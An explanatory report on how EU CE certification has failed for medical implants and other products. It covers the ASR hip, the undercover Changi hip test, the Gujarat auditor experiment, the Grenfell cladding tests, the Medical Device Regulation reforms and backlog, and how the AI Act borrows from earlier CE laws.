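DePuy got both versions onto the European market by claiming "substantial equivalence", according to *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants*. A manufacturer using this route argues that its implant is similar to one already on sale, and can then sometimes avoid running its own clinical trial. Some older implants had a good record. Surgeons had replaced only one of 440 Birmingham hips, a metal-on-metal resurfacing design, after an average of 3.3 years. But a few good years with one design are weak evidence about another, because a small change in shape can affect how the surfaces wear.

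The problem was found through joint registries, which record how often surgeons have to replace each kind of implant. The Australian registry reported high replacement rates for the ASR in 2007 and 2008, and the British registry did so in 2009. The recall came roughly three years after the first registry warning. *Precaution, governance and the failure of medical implants* blames a systemic failure in Britain, where it was unclear who had to act on such data.

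Nothing suggests that DePuy secretly changed the material, as PIP did. A surprise visit to the factory or a look at its purchase records would probably have found nothing wrong. The missing evidence was about how this particular joint would wear inside patients over several years, and auditing could not have supplied it. *Medical Implants* (2012), a submission to a British parliamentary committee by the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine and the BMJ, objected to the lack of clinical data before sale and to how much the law left to the notified body's discretion.

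The United States didn't approve the resurfacing version, but its 510(k) route is a similar shortcut, requiring only substantial equivalence to an earlier device. *From Registry to Reality* reports that the Institute of Medicine, an American advisory body, wanted to abolish the route because the route could not assure safety and effectiveness. Approval by similarity is therefore a weakness of device regulation in general, and Europe's use of private certifiers doesn't explain it.

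### Offering certifiers a bad product

In 2012 the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph, a British newspaper, tested the certifiers. Their reporters invented a hip implant called the Changi, modelled on a metal-on-metal device that had already been recalled worldwide. They presented it to 14 notified bodies in five countries and asked for quotations, according to Medical Xpress' *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation* (2012).

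The reporters posed as representatives of a Chinese company. *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval* (Cohen, 2012) describes one of their meetings, in an office block in Seoul. The dossier disclosed the hip's main defect, saying that tests had shown potentially toxic levels of metal ions in the body, according to Medindia's *Joint study finds EU agencies responsible for safety of medical devices*.

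According to Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation*, the Changi got provisional approval in Slovakia and the Czech Republic, and one certifier's representative said they were on the side of the manufacturer, not the patients. Fierce Biotech's *EU notified bodies accused of improperly competing for device business* reports that in Turkey, two notified bodies offered to loosen requirements to speed up approval.

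The certifiers had a reasonable defence. A spokesman for one, SGS, said that the full technical review would have caught the problems and kept the hip from getting a CE mark. Another, ITC, said it had complied with the law. Hungary's health authority investigated the claims about Hungarian certifiers and found that they had not issued a certificate, signed a contract or made an offer, according to the Hungarian government's *Investigation ends regarding certification procedure suspected of being inappropriate*.

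The reporters stopped before any final review, so nobody knows how many of the 14 would have certified the Changi. The investigation is better evidence of how certifiers sold their services than of how they assessed implants. The sales talk still matters, because manufacturers can choose their certifier. It is also hard to excuse provisionally approving a hip when toxic metal was documented in its own dossier.

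The other well-known test involved fruit netting. Jet Schouten, a Dutch journalist working with Carl Heneghan of Oxford University, presented the kind of net that holds supermarket oranges as a transvaginal mesh, an implant that supports organs in the pelvis. Oxford's Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine dates the test to 2014, but it became famous through the Implant Files, an international media investigation published in 2018. Schouten's file included a fake literature review. An Austrian notified body saw "no problem" with it in 2015, according to The Medical Republic's *Are we all just medical implant guinea pigs?*, which says the net came close to approval.

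*Polémique sur les DM*, in Le Quotidien du Pharmacien, reports that SNITEM, the French trade association for medical technology, put the story among the "enormities" that could pass for fake news. SNITEM has an obvious interest in saying so, but Schouten did only come close to approval and never got a certificate. She also used false documents, so her test mainly shows that a certifier can be deceived, which PIP had already shown. The Changi test is more worrying, because the certifiers only had to read what they were given.

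RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, produced less dramatic but probably better evidence when it examined the technical files of real mesh implants and found shortcomings in files for products already on the market. Some manufacturers later reported that they had improved their files and that their notified bodies had audited the new versions and found them compliant. A poor file doesn't prove that an implant is dangerous, but certifiers work largely from these files, and they had either missed or tolerated the faults RIVM found.

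### Do devices approved first in Europe have more safety problems?

Scandals and undercover tests can't show how often certification fails, because journalists look for bad cases. In *Comparison of Rates of Safety Issues and Reporting of Trial Outcomes*, Hwang, Sokolov and colleagues (2016) instead followed 309 new devices for the heart, the nervous system, and bones and joints that received a CE mark between 2005 and 2010, and looked for safety alerts and recalls up to January 2016.

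TCTMD's *Medical Devices Approved More Quickly in EU Face More Safety Alerts* gives the main figures:

| | Approved first in Europe | Approved first in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Devices | 232 | 77 |
| Devices with a safety alert or recall | 62 (27%) | 11 (14%) |

After adjusting for differences between the devices, Hwang and colleagues found that at any given time after approval, a device approved first in Europe was about three times as likely to have its first alert or recall as one approved first in the United States (hazard ratio 2.9, 95 percent confidence interval 1.4 to 6.2). The interval is wide because only 11 of the American-first devices had an alert or recall, so the true ratio could be much closer to one and a half, or to six. For recalls alone, the rate was 4.6 times as high, according to NeuroNews' *Medical devices available in the EU before the USA*.

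Early approval also brings early benefits. For devices that needed the strictest form of American approval, the median gap between European and American approval was 36 months. If such a device saves lives, some patients who could have been saved will die during a three-year wait, and a count of recalls leaves out those deaths. In an interview with TCTMD, Hwang accepted that Europe does a good job of approving valuable devices quickly, but said that the same speed lets in riskier or ineffective ones.

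The benefit of early approval may also be smaller than the gap suggests. Hwang cited research by Matthew Grennan and colleagues, who found that European doctors make little use of a new device until its clinical trial results are published. That can take a long time. Hwang and colleagues counted 75 devices in their sample as major innovations, and only 49 percent of these had published results from their main trials. If doctors wait, early approval does less good than its supporters hope and less harm than the recall figures might suggest.

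Firms also choose where to launch first. A company with thin evidence has a good reason to start in Europe, so the two groups of devices may have differed in quality before any regulator saw them. About 100 of the 232 devices approved first in Europe had no American approval. The possible difference in quality makes it harder to say that a European certifier would do worse than the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with the same device. But if firms take their weaker devices to Europe because its requirements are lower, the rules are still partly responsible for the quality of the devices European patients get.

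American studies also give reason to doubt that more trials alone would have closed the gap that Hwang and colleagues found. *Risk of Recall Among Medical Devices* found that devices approved through the strictest American route, which requires clinical trials, had a substantially higher risk of recall than earlier research had reported. A later study, described in RAPS's *Study highlights limits of premarket evaluation for identifying recalls*, found no consistent link between serious recalls and the clinical evidence that manufacturers supplied before approval. Regulators demand more evidence for riskier devices, however, so the link could be missing even if the evidence helps.

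Whether PIP was an exception is harder to settle because outsiders can't see the evidence European certifiers saw. Wild, Erdös and Zechmeister (2014), in *Contrasting clinical evidence for market authorisation of cardio-vascular devices*, studied 27 newly CE-marked heart devices, only seven of which also had American approval. They couldn't get the clinical data that the notified bodies had used, so they used Austrian assessments made for health insurance at about the same time instead. Earlier, Heneghan and colleagues had asked manufacturers for the data behind 192 withdrawn or recalled devices. Only four manufacturers supplied it, according to *How Does Medical Device Regulation Perform in the United States*.

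*Scoping review on regulation, implementation and postmarket surveillance of medical devices* reports that one notified body declined by email to share clinical data because it was "a client working on behalf of the manufacturer". The *Schmitt* ruling made clear that this is legally wrong, although manufacturers do pay notified bodies for their work.

### What happens when the client no longer chooses the auditor?

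It is hard to prove that auditors go easy on the firms that pay them, because usually nobody knows what an honest audit would have found. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, got around this problem with an experiment on pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat.

From 1996, highly polluting factories in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor, who measured their pollution three times a year and reported to the state regulator. The rules barred an audit firm from working for the same factory for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. But factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit that would typically cost around 40,000 to do properly, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

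The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat and ran for two years. The researchers randomly put about half of the factories into a reformed system, which had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each factory an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20 percent of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
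- In the second year, auditors whose readings were closest to the repeat readings earned 52,500 rupees, and the least accurate earned 35,000.

Near the end, the engineers also re-measured pollution at some of the other factories, whose auditors did not expect it. This let the researchers compare the auditors' reports with the actual pollution under both systems.

Under the old system, the reports were badly wrong. Auditors reported that 93 percent of factories met the limit for dust particles from boiler chimneys, but 59 percent of the repeat readings were over it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit:

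| | Factory hires the auditor | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings of all pollutants falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | about 5% |
| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings in the same range, according to the repeat checks | 19% | 14% |

The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent, though the remaining cluster of dust readings shows that some continued. Factories under the reformed system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Nearly all of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, which had the most to fear because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed.

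Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time (15 of 34 in the second year), and they reported more pollution at the factories assigned to them than at the factories that had hired them. This is good evidence that the auditors knew how to do honest work and that the system in which factories hired their own auditors discouraged it. Replacing the auditors with better ones but keeping that system would probably have achieved much less than changing the system did.

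The researchers introduced the reform as a package, so the experiment can't show which part had the most effect. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus had its own effect. Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts depend on one another. Higher fees without checks would just give auditors more money, and auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency if there were random checks but no random assignment. They estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and, more tentatively, that its benefits were $7,300. Gujarat made random assignment compulsory in 2015, according to J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

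European product certification has the same basic conflict of interest, but the results apply only partly. Another engineer can check a pollution reading by repeating it ten days later. A notified body, however, judges whether a design file is convincing or a quality system is adequate, and two honest assessors may disagree. Paying certifiers for accuracy would therefore be difficult, except where they rely on laboratory tests that someone else can repeat.

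Random assignment would also be harder, because assessing a heart valve takes specialised knowledge and a new certifier needs time to learn a manufacturer's products. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where learning about a client is expensive. PMLive's *Medical devices probe uncovers need for "drastic regulatory changes"* reports that there were 58 notified bodies for medical devices at the time of the Implant Files, and presumably only some of them could assess any given implant.

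Large certifiers also have more to lose from a scandal than small pollution auditors, which may keep them more honest. Duflo and colleagues also accept this, but point out that American financial auditing and credit rating had very few firms and still produced unreliable reports. No one has shown that notified bodies invent results, as many of Gujarat's auditors apparently did. The experiment makes it more likely that payment by the client weakens certification in Europe, but its results don't show by how much.

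The unannounced re-check seems the easiest part to copy. A public authority could take a few certified products from a warehouse each year, test them, and compare the results with the certifier's file. This could work even if manufacturers still chose and paid their certifiers.

### Grenfell Tower and the choice of specimen

In June 2017 a fire at Grenfell Tower, a block of flats in London, killed 72 people. The fire spread quickly mainly because of the cladding. The panels, Reynobond 55 PE, had a plastic core between two thin sheets of aluminium. Their manufacturer, Arconic, had sold them in Britain with a certificate from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certification body. The certificate relied on a European standard fire test, although it was not a CE assessment.

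Installers could fix the panels in two ways. They could rivet flat panels to a frame, or fold the panels into shallow boxes, called cassettes, and hang them on hidden rails. The Grenfell Tower Inquiry's *The testing and marketing of key products* (2024) describes what happened when a French laboratory tested both versions for Arconic in December 2004:

| | Riveted panel (Test 5A) | Cassette (Test 5B) |
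|---|---|---|
| Result | Class B, a fairly good rating | Stopped after 850 seconds because the fire was releasing more than 400 kW of heat |
| Did Arconic send it to the BBA? | Yes | No |
| Used on Grenfell Tower? | No | Yes |

The European test normally averages the results from at least three specimens. This guards against one unusually good or bad specimen, but it can't correct for testing a different version from the one installed on the building.

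Arconic's contract required it to give the BBA full particulars of any test data it had. The Inquiry concluded that the company had "deliberately and dishonestly" concealed the cassette result. Claude Schmidt, who gave evidence for Arconic, rejected the word "deliberate" and said the BBA had never asked about the test. But he agreed that sending only the riveted result could be seen as a misleading half-truth, according to Inside Housing's *Grenfell Tower Inquiry diary week 24*.

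The BBA could have noticed the gap without Arconic's help. The laboratory's report stated that Class B applied only to the riveted version, while the BBA's certificate covered both versions. The BBA had agreed to assess the panel as it left the factory, before cutting or folding, and so treated the method of fixing as irrelevant. The Inquiry called this approach "fundamentally unsound".

Even the good result may not have been fair. In 2016 an Arconic manager wrote in an internal email that the company had got Class B by "arranging" the system to pass. The Inquiry didn't find out exactly what this meant, but noted that the riveted test had used an air gap of at least 50 mm, compared with a more realistic 20 mm in later tests. It thought the test probably didn't represent how builders would use the panels. A manufacturer that controls the specimen can improve a result through details that a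 reader of the report may not recognise as important.

The certificate also stayed in use after tests no longer supported it. In November 2013 the riveted panel was rated only C and the cassette E, according to Inside Housing's *How the products used in Grenfell Tower's cladding system were tested*. Arconic told its sales teams to stop using the B rating from February 2014. That April, its British saleswoman still sent the old certificate to the team refurbishing Grenfell Tower.

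### Four causes of failure

These cases suggest four ways in which a certificate can end up on a dangerous product:

| Cause | Clearest case | What might have prevented it |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud: the product isn't what the file describes | PIP | Surprise visits, checks of purchases, tests of units that the auditor picks |
| Weak evidence: the file is accurate but doesn't show that the product is safe | ASR hip | Clinical data on the new implant, and a quick response to registry data |
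| Lax auditors: the warning is there, but the auditor ignores it or doesn't look | Gujarat's pollution audits | An auditor whom the client neither chooses nor pays, and random re-checks |
| Wrong specimen: the test result is for a different version from the one in use | Grenfell Tower's cladding | Tests of every version on sale, and access to all earlier results |

Most failures have more than one cause. Arconic concealed a test result, and the BBA didn't look closely enough at the result it had. The French courts also found lax auditing in the PIP case. The evidence for the Changi hip was weak, and the certifiers seemed unconcerned about that.

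PIP was therefore unusual in how brazenly it cheated, but certifiers normally depended on what manufacturers chose to show them, as PIP's did. How often each cause leads to harm is unknown, because these cases reached the public through courts, journalists and inquiries.

The remedies also can't replace one another. A fully independent auditor reviewing the file on the ASR hip would still have had no long-term data on it. A large clinical trial of PIP's implants using the approved gel would have revealed nothing about the ones PIP filled with something else.

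## What did the medical device reforms change, and what did they cost?

After the PIP scandal, the EU made it harder to become a notified body for medical devices and harder to get a certificate from one. It began with quick changes under the existing law in 2012 and 2013. It then adopted the Medical Device Regulation in 2017 and began to apply it in May 2021.

The reforms dealt with several of the weaknesses that PIP had exploited. They also led to a shortage of notified bodies and long waits for certificates, and the EU has let devices with old certificates stay on sale until 2027 or 2028. It is still unclear how much safer patients are as a result.

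### Inspecting the certifiers

In February 2012 the Commission and the member states agreed on a plan of measures that needed no new law, starting with the notified bodies. Each country authorised and supervised its own, and some countries were much less careful than others. Because a certificate from one EU country is valid in all of them, one careless authority could put patients across the EU at risk.

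By the end of 2012, nearly all countries with notified bodies for high-risk devices had re-examined and confirmed them, according to the European Commission's *Implementation of the Joint Plan for Immediate Actions* (2014). In at least eight countries this led to corrective measures or limits on what a notified body could assess, and one body asked to give up its status. The national authorities were checking their own earlier decisions, so from February 2013 experts from the Commission and other countries joined them in examining notified bodies. These joint assessments were voluntary at first.

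By May 2014 the teams had examined at least one notified body in 22 of the 23 countries that had any. Every assessment found 5 to 20 failures to meet the requirements. In about half the countries, the notified body had one to six major failures. The most common problems were poor evidence that staff were qualified, superficial reviews of manufacturers' clinical evaluations, and weak sampling of technical files for medium-risk devices.

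This is better evidence than the undercover test with the Changi hip, because the teams went to nearly every country instead of looking for likely offenders. They usually examined only one body per country, and the findings don't show how many unsafe devices these bodies had certified. Still, the findings make it hard to believe that only a few certifiers did poor work.

The notified bodies had to correct the problems to keep their status. In serious cases, authorities suspended a body or limited its work, and sometimes made it reassess every certificate it had issued. One lost its authorisation completely. Several others stopped work during 2013 before anyone had announced a joint assessment of them. The Commission doesn't say how many or why, though the prospect of an inspection may have been one reason.

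*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 920/2013* (2013) then made joint assessments compulsory before a country could authorise a notified body or renew its authorisation. By April 2014, teams had carried out five joint assessments, and one applicant had failed. Under the Medical Device Regulation, a joint team also fully re-examines each notified body after three years and every fourth year after that, according to *Designation, re-assessment and notification of conformity assessment bodies and notified bodies* (2022), guidance from the MDCG, the group of national device authorities.

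### Surprise visits

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) gave notified bodies detailed advice on how to catch a fraud like PIP's. It recommended that they visit each manufacturer unannounced at least once every three years, and more often if its devices are high-risk. Each visit should last at least a day and involve at least two auditors. The auditors should check a recently made device, preferably one from the production line, against the technical file, and test it if necessary.

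Where a manufacturer could swap one raw material for another, the auditors should also compare the amount of material it bought with the number of products it made. This check would have shown that PIP bought none of the approved gel in 2004.

Auditors can't easily make unannounced visits to a factory in a country that requires a visa, so the Commission suggested that manufacturers sign invitations with the date of the visit left blank. Manufacturers would pay for the visits and for the devices that the auditors tested.

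But the Recommendation wasn't binding, and notified bodies had long had the power to make surprise visits and mostly hadn't used it. Joint teams assessed 22 bodies between February 2013 and February 2014, three to four years after the discovery of PIP's fraud. Only five had made any surprise visits. Another 14 had reserved the right in their contracts, general terms or certificates but had never exercised it. Commercial pressure may explain some of the reluctance, since a notified body that makes surprise visits is less attractive to clients than a rival that doesn't.

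Pressure from national authorities seems to have helped. At a meeting in Brussels in April 2014, 41 of the 42 notified bodies present said their authorities had asked them to take account of the Recommendation. Most had begun trials or made real visits.

The Medical Device Regulation made surprise visits compulsory, with tests of samples, but requires them only every five years. If a notified body does no more than this, a fraud that starts at a random point between two visits will last two and a half years on average before the next one, compared with a year and a half if visits were every three years. PIP's fraud lasted more than seven years, so even a five-year interval would have led to at least one surprise visit. The bigger problem is that a manufacturer may guess after a visit that it's safe for several years.

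For devices in the highest risk class, the Regulation also adds a check to the ordinary surveillance audits, which take place at least once a year. The notified body must test essential materials and, where appropriate, compare the quantities bought with the quantities used. This may well be more useful than the surprise visits against a PIP-style fraud, because it happens more often and doesn't depend on surprise. But the words "where appropriate" could let an auditor skip the comparison.

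### What the Regulation added

Before proposing the new law in September 2012, the Commission used the PIP case as a "stress test" for its draft. The draft kept the system of private certifiers. Parliament had a chance to change this in October 2013 but stopped short of requiring pre-market approval of the American kind, as RAPS's *European Parliament Passes Medical Device Reform Measures* (2013) reports. Manufacturers therefore still choose and pay the body that certifies their devices. Most of the Regulation's other changes respond to failures that were well known by then:

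| Failure | Example | What the Regulation requires |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors always announced their visits | PIP | Surprise visits at least every five years, with tests of samples |
| A manufacturer relied on its implant's similarity to another | ASR hip | Clinical investigations for implants and the highest-risk devices, with exceptions, and tighter limits on claims of similarity |
| Nobody checked the certifier's view of the clinical evidence | Changi hip | An expert panel's opinion on the notified body's assessment, for certain high-risk devices |
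| Outsiders couldn't see the clinical evidence | Recalled devices whose makers refused to share data | A public summary of safety and clinical performance for implants and the highest-risk devices, and a public database |
| Reports of problems were late or scattered | PIP | Manufacturers must report serious incidents within 15 days at most, through a shared database |

The stronger requirements for clinical evidence are probably the most important of these, because surprise visits would not have exposed the ASR's defects. Under the Regulation, the manufacturer of such an implant can rely on a competitor's device only if a contract gives it full access to the competitor's technical file, and few competitors will agree to that.

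The expert panels are a weaker safeguard, because a notified body can depart from a panel's opinion if it justifies doing so. The database, Eudamed, has been delayed. In 2024, three years after the Regulation began to apply, the EU had to amend the law to introduce it in stages.

### The shortage of notified bodies

Under the Regulation, existing notified bodies had to apply again and pass a joint assessment. In 2018 there were 58 notified bodies for medical devices under the old rules. In 2020 only 18 had authorisation under the new ones, according to the *Medical Device Survey 2023* (2024) from Team-NB, the notified bodies' European association. The number rose to 25 in 2021, 36 in 2022 and 42 in 2023.

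By February 2026 there were 52 notified bodies, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute's *Study supporting the monitoring of the availability of medical devices* (2026), a survey for the Commission that every notified body answered. We can't tell from these totals how many of the original 58 failed, merged or decided not to apply. But the EU had far fewer certifiers in the years when manufacturers of existing devices needed new certificates.

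The same survey gives running totals of applications and certificates under the Regulation:

| | Applications | Certificates | Certificates per 100 applications |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | 1,840 | 224 | 12 |
| October 2022 | 8,120 | 1,990 | 25 |
| October 2023 | 17,846 | 5,599 | 31 |
| October 2024 | 28,037 | 10,497 | 37 |
| February 2026 | 32,898 | 18,010 | 55 |

The gap of nearly 15,000 between applications and certificates in February 2026 is an unreliable measure of the backlog. The applications include ones that notified bodies refused or manufacturers withdrew, and 9,724 were for changes to existing certificates. One application can also lead to several certificates, and only a little over half of the certificates were first-time certificates. Notified bodies do seem to be catching up, because between October 2024 and February 2026 the total number of applications grew by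 about 4,900 and the number of certificates by about 7,500.

Certification is still slow. For a certificate covering only the quality system, 62 percent of notified bodies reported needing 13 to 18 months after signing the contract. When they also had to certify the product, 51 percent reported needing 13 to 18 months, 31 percent 19 to 24 months, and 10 percent longer. Before the contract is signed, manufacturers usually wait up to two months while the notified body considers the application and prepares the contract.

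The notified bodies put part of the blame on manufacturers. Only 14 of the 52 said that more than half of the submissions they received were complete. Their claim is plausible because the Regulation requires evidence that many manufacturers had never needed before, though the notified bodies have an interest in blaming their clients.

Notified bodies had refused 989 applications by February 2026, about 3 percent. The refusal rate is a poor measure of strictness. The most common reasons for refusal were that the device fell outside the body's authorised field or that the application was incomplete. A manufacturer whose evidence is too weak may improve it, withdraw the application or never apply, and none of these counts as a refusal.

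### Postponed deadlines

The EU had planned to let manufacturers sell devices with old certificates until May 2024 at the latest. By March 2023 notified bodies had issued fewer than 3,000 certificates for almost 11,000 applications, and hospitals risked losing devices they needed. That month the EU adopted Regulation 2023/607, which extended the deadline to the end of 2027 for most implants and other higher-risk devices, and to the end of 2028 for the rest.

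To get the extension, manufacturers had to meet conditions, including applying for a new certificate by May 2024. That deadline probably explains why notified bodies received about 5,600 applications between February and June of that year, the largest rise between any two surveys. The European Parliament (2024) described the repeated extensions as a way to prevent market withdrawals and keep devices available.

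This was probably better than letting thousands of devices disappear at once. But it means that in 2027, ten years after the EU decided the old directive was too weak, a hospital could still buy an implant certified under it. The new rules on incident reporting already apply to such an implant, but the stricter rules on clinical evidence don't apply until it needs a new certificate.

The delays and costs have also affected which devices patients can get. In explaining its 2025 proposal to revise the Regulation, the European Commission says its evaluation found that certain devices, especially innovative and niche ones, had become less available. The Commission doesn't say how many devices manufacturers withdrew, or how many they would have withdrawn anyway.

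The Commission calls compliance costs "high and often disproportionate". It estimates that its proposal would save more than €3 billion a year across medical devices and laboratory diagnostics. That is almost 2 percent of Europe's €170 billion medical technology market, or about €80,000 a year for each of its 38,000 companies. Some of the savings would go to others, such as notified bodies. The estimate combines many measures, so it doesn't show what a manufacturer pays for a certificate, and it comes from the institution that wants the changes.

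### Did safety improve?

According to the Commission's evaluation, patients are beginning to benefit from safer and better-performing devices and from more transparency. But the evaluation found that incomplete or unevenly assessed clinical evidence limits "the ability to demonstrate" that the rules achieve their safety aims. So although the evaluation supports the claim that notified bodies now face stricter rules and closer supervision, it gives much less reason to believe that devices injure fewer patients.

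Better outcome data would be hard to get so soon. The first registry warning about the ASR hip came four years after its launch. On the same timescale, a faulty hip that a notified body certified in 2023 would attract attention only in 2027. Incident counts are a poor substitute because the Regulation is meant to make manufacturers report more, so the count could rise even as devices become safer.

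Joint registries could provide a better test, because researchers could use them to compare how often surgeons replace hip and knee implants certified under the old and new rules. Even this comparison would favour the new rules if manufacturers recertified their best implants and dropped the others. That would be a benefit of the Regulation, but it would not show that notified bodies had become better at finding bad implants.

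Registries would also not record the harm from devices that are no longer available. If a surgeon can't get a catheter small enough for a baby, no one files an incident report. The European Parliament singled out devices for children and rare diseases as areas where financial and administrative difficulties persist. A fair assessment of the reforms would have to count patients who went without a device as well as those who avoided a bad implant.

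### The proposal to loosen the rules

In October 2024, Parliament debated how quickly to revise the Regulation. Liberals, greens and socialists opposed a fast-track reform, and the final resolution set no timetable (Fortuna, 2024, *European Parliament softens stance on overhaul of medical device rules*). In *S&Ds*, its statement on the vote, the socialist S&D Group insisted on a thorough impact assessment first. It had resisted a demand from the centre-right European People's Party to abolish device recertification without one.

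The Commission proposed a revision on 16 December 2025, without an impact assessment. It argued that there were no viable alternatives to its measures and that an assessment was neither necessary nor appropriate, given the timing. The proposal includes the end of routine recertification. Its main changes are:

- Certificates would no longer expire after five years at most. Notified bodies would review devices periodically instead, depending on the risk.
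- Manufacturers could rely more easily on clinical data from an equivalent device, and in more cases on non-clinical data alone.
- Some devices, including certain software and reusable surgical instruments, would move to a lower risk class.
- Manufacturers would have 30 days instead of 15 to report serious incidents that involve no death, serious deterioration of health or public health threat.
- Devices for rare conditions and breakthrough devices would get priority in certification.
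- Experts from the Commission and other member states would take part in the regular monitoring of notified bodies.

Ending recertification may matter less than it seems. TÜV renewed PIP's approval in 2004 and 2007 without noticing the fraud then under way. A periodic review that includes tests and purchase records could be more useful than a renewal based on paperwork. But notified bodies might do the reviews badly, and without an expiry date there would be less pressure to improve them.

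The change to clinical evidence is more worrying, because the ASR reached the market through a claim of similarity. A new trial would probably waste money for a type of suture that surgeons have used for decades, but it may well be worth its cost for a new joint implant. Much depends on how strictly notified bodies interpret "equivalent". The joint assessments of 2013 and 2014 give some reason for concern, because superficial reviews of clinical evaluations were among the most common problems they found.

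MedTech Europe (2024), the manufacturers' main association, asked for less administrative burden and a single body to govern the whole system. The Commission's changes did not include such a body and left member states responsible for notified bodies. In 2026 the association broadly supported the changes for laboratory diagnostics but wanted some of them strengthened, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*.

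Notified bodies are more divided. TÜV-Verband, which represents German testing companies including PIP's certifier, warned on 3 December 2026 that fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from those checks, so they have a financial interest in the question, as manufacturers do.

It is harder to tell what clinicians and patients think. The Commission received 427 valid submissions when it asked for evidence in autumn 2025. Companies and business associations sent 61 percent of them, and consumer organisations sent one submission. The Commission didn't count clinicians or patients separately, though some may have replied through charities or universities, or as individuals. The Commission reports broad support for simplification, which is unsurprising because most submissions came from business, and adds that respondents in all groups wanted to maintain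 safety standards.

Earlier in 2025, the European Commission had held a workshop for health professionals, users and patients, according to its *2025 Annual Progress Report on Simplification, Implementation and Enforcement* (2025). Patients have interests on both sides, since they need devices to be available as well as safe. The doctors and researchers who complained in 2012 about the lack of clinical data before sale would have good reason to object to the looser rules on evidence.

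The proposal would also remove medical devices that use AI from the AI Act's main regime for high-risk systems and leave their assessment to the device rules. DNV, a Norwegian notified body, welcomed the prospect of a more unified framework, according to Medical Device Network. Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation in Dresden, also supported the idea but expected a "disorderly transition", in which the status of important requirements such as human oversight might be unclear. TÜV-Verband opposes the exemption.

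Parliament's health committee adopted its position on 3 December 2026. It largely kept the Commission's proposal but made some changes, according to RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions*. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a final text, manufacturers have to work towards the existing deadlines of 2027 and 2028.

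## Which parts of the CE system does the AI Act copy, and which does it change?

The EU built the AI Act largely from parts of earlier CE laws. A provider (a company that develops an AI system or sells it under its own name) must follow much the same steps as a drill manufacturer, from compiling a technical file to applying the CE mark, which can be digital. The biggest change is that general-purpose AI models, such as those behind chatbots, have separate rules and never get a CE mark.

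The EU passed the Act in 2024 and amended it in July 2026, before the rules for high-risk systems began to apply. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up text by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the Act as it now stands.

### Two ways to be high-risk

An AI system can be high-risk because of the product it belongs to. This applies if the system is a product that needs an outside assessment under one of the laws in Annex I, or is a safety component of such a product. Annex I includes the laws on toys, lifts and medical devices. Software that looks for tumours in scans, for example, is itself a medical device.

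A system can also be high-risk because of its use. Annex III lists uses in eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration, and justice and elections. A program that ranks job applicants is on the list, although it can't physically injure anyone.

The provider makes the first judgement about whether its system is high-risk. It may decide that a system listed in Annex III isn't, for instance because the system performs only a narrow procedural task. This exception doesn't cover systems that profile people. The provider must document its reasons and register the system in an EU database, but it needs nobody's approval. That gives AI providers an opening similar to the one used by sellers of magnetic balls, who avoided the toy rules by claiming that their products weren't toys. Authorities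 will at least be able to see in the database which providers have used the exception.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amends the AI Act, also narrows the term "safety component". AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or performance no longer counts as one, unless its failure would endanger health or safety.

The same law postpones the rules for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and for Annex I products from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Union says this is because standards were late and national authorities were slow to be set up.

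The Commission wanted the rules to start six or twelve months after it confirmed that standards and other compliance tools were available, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, so the rules may start before the Commission has cited the standards, as happened with medical devices. But under the Commission's plan, the companies whose experts write the standards would have had a reason to finish late, so fixed dates are probably better.

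A provider that has lawfully sold one unit of a system before the relevant date can keep selling identical units without an assessment until it significantly changes the design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline, 2 August 2030. Most providers update their software often, so many will probably lose this exemption fairly soon. It still gives them a reason to launch before the relevant date and to put off major improvements.

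### What comes from earlier CE laws

| Part of the AI Act | Nearest CE ancestor | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| Requirements (Articles 8 to 15) | Essential requirements | They protect fundamental rights as well as health and safety |
| Quality system (Article 17) | Quality-assurance modules D, E and H | Every provider of a high-risk system needs one, even if nobody audits it |
| Harmonised standards (Article 40) | Presumption of conformity | Standards can also cover general-purpose models |
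| Common specifications (Article 41) | The Commission's fallback for medical devices | The Commission can also use them if standards neglect fundamental rights |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | Modules A to H | Two new procedures for Annex III; product laws keep their own |
| Serious incident reports (Article 73) | Incident reports for medical devices | They include breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights |

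The Act's requirements are as general as those for machines. Providers must manage risks, use suitable data, document the system, build in automatic logging, give users clear instructions and allow for human oversight. The system must also reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The Act sets no numerical threshold for any of these. It requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods, which suggests legislators didn't think the existing ones were good enough.

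The AI Act's rule on quality systems is stricter than the CE rule it is based on. A drill manufacturer that certifies its own product doesn't need a formal quality system, but the provider of a program that ranks job applicants does. The provider must have written procedures for design, testing, data management, record-keeping and incident reports, though small firms can follow some of these rules in a simplified way.

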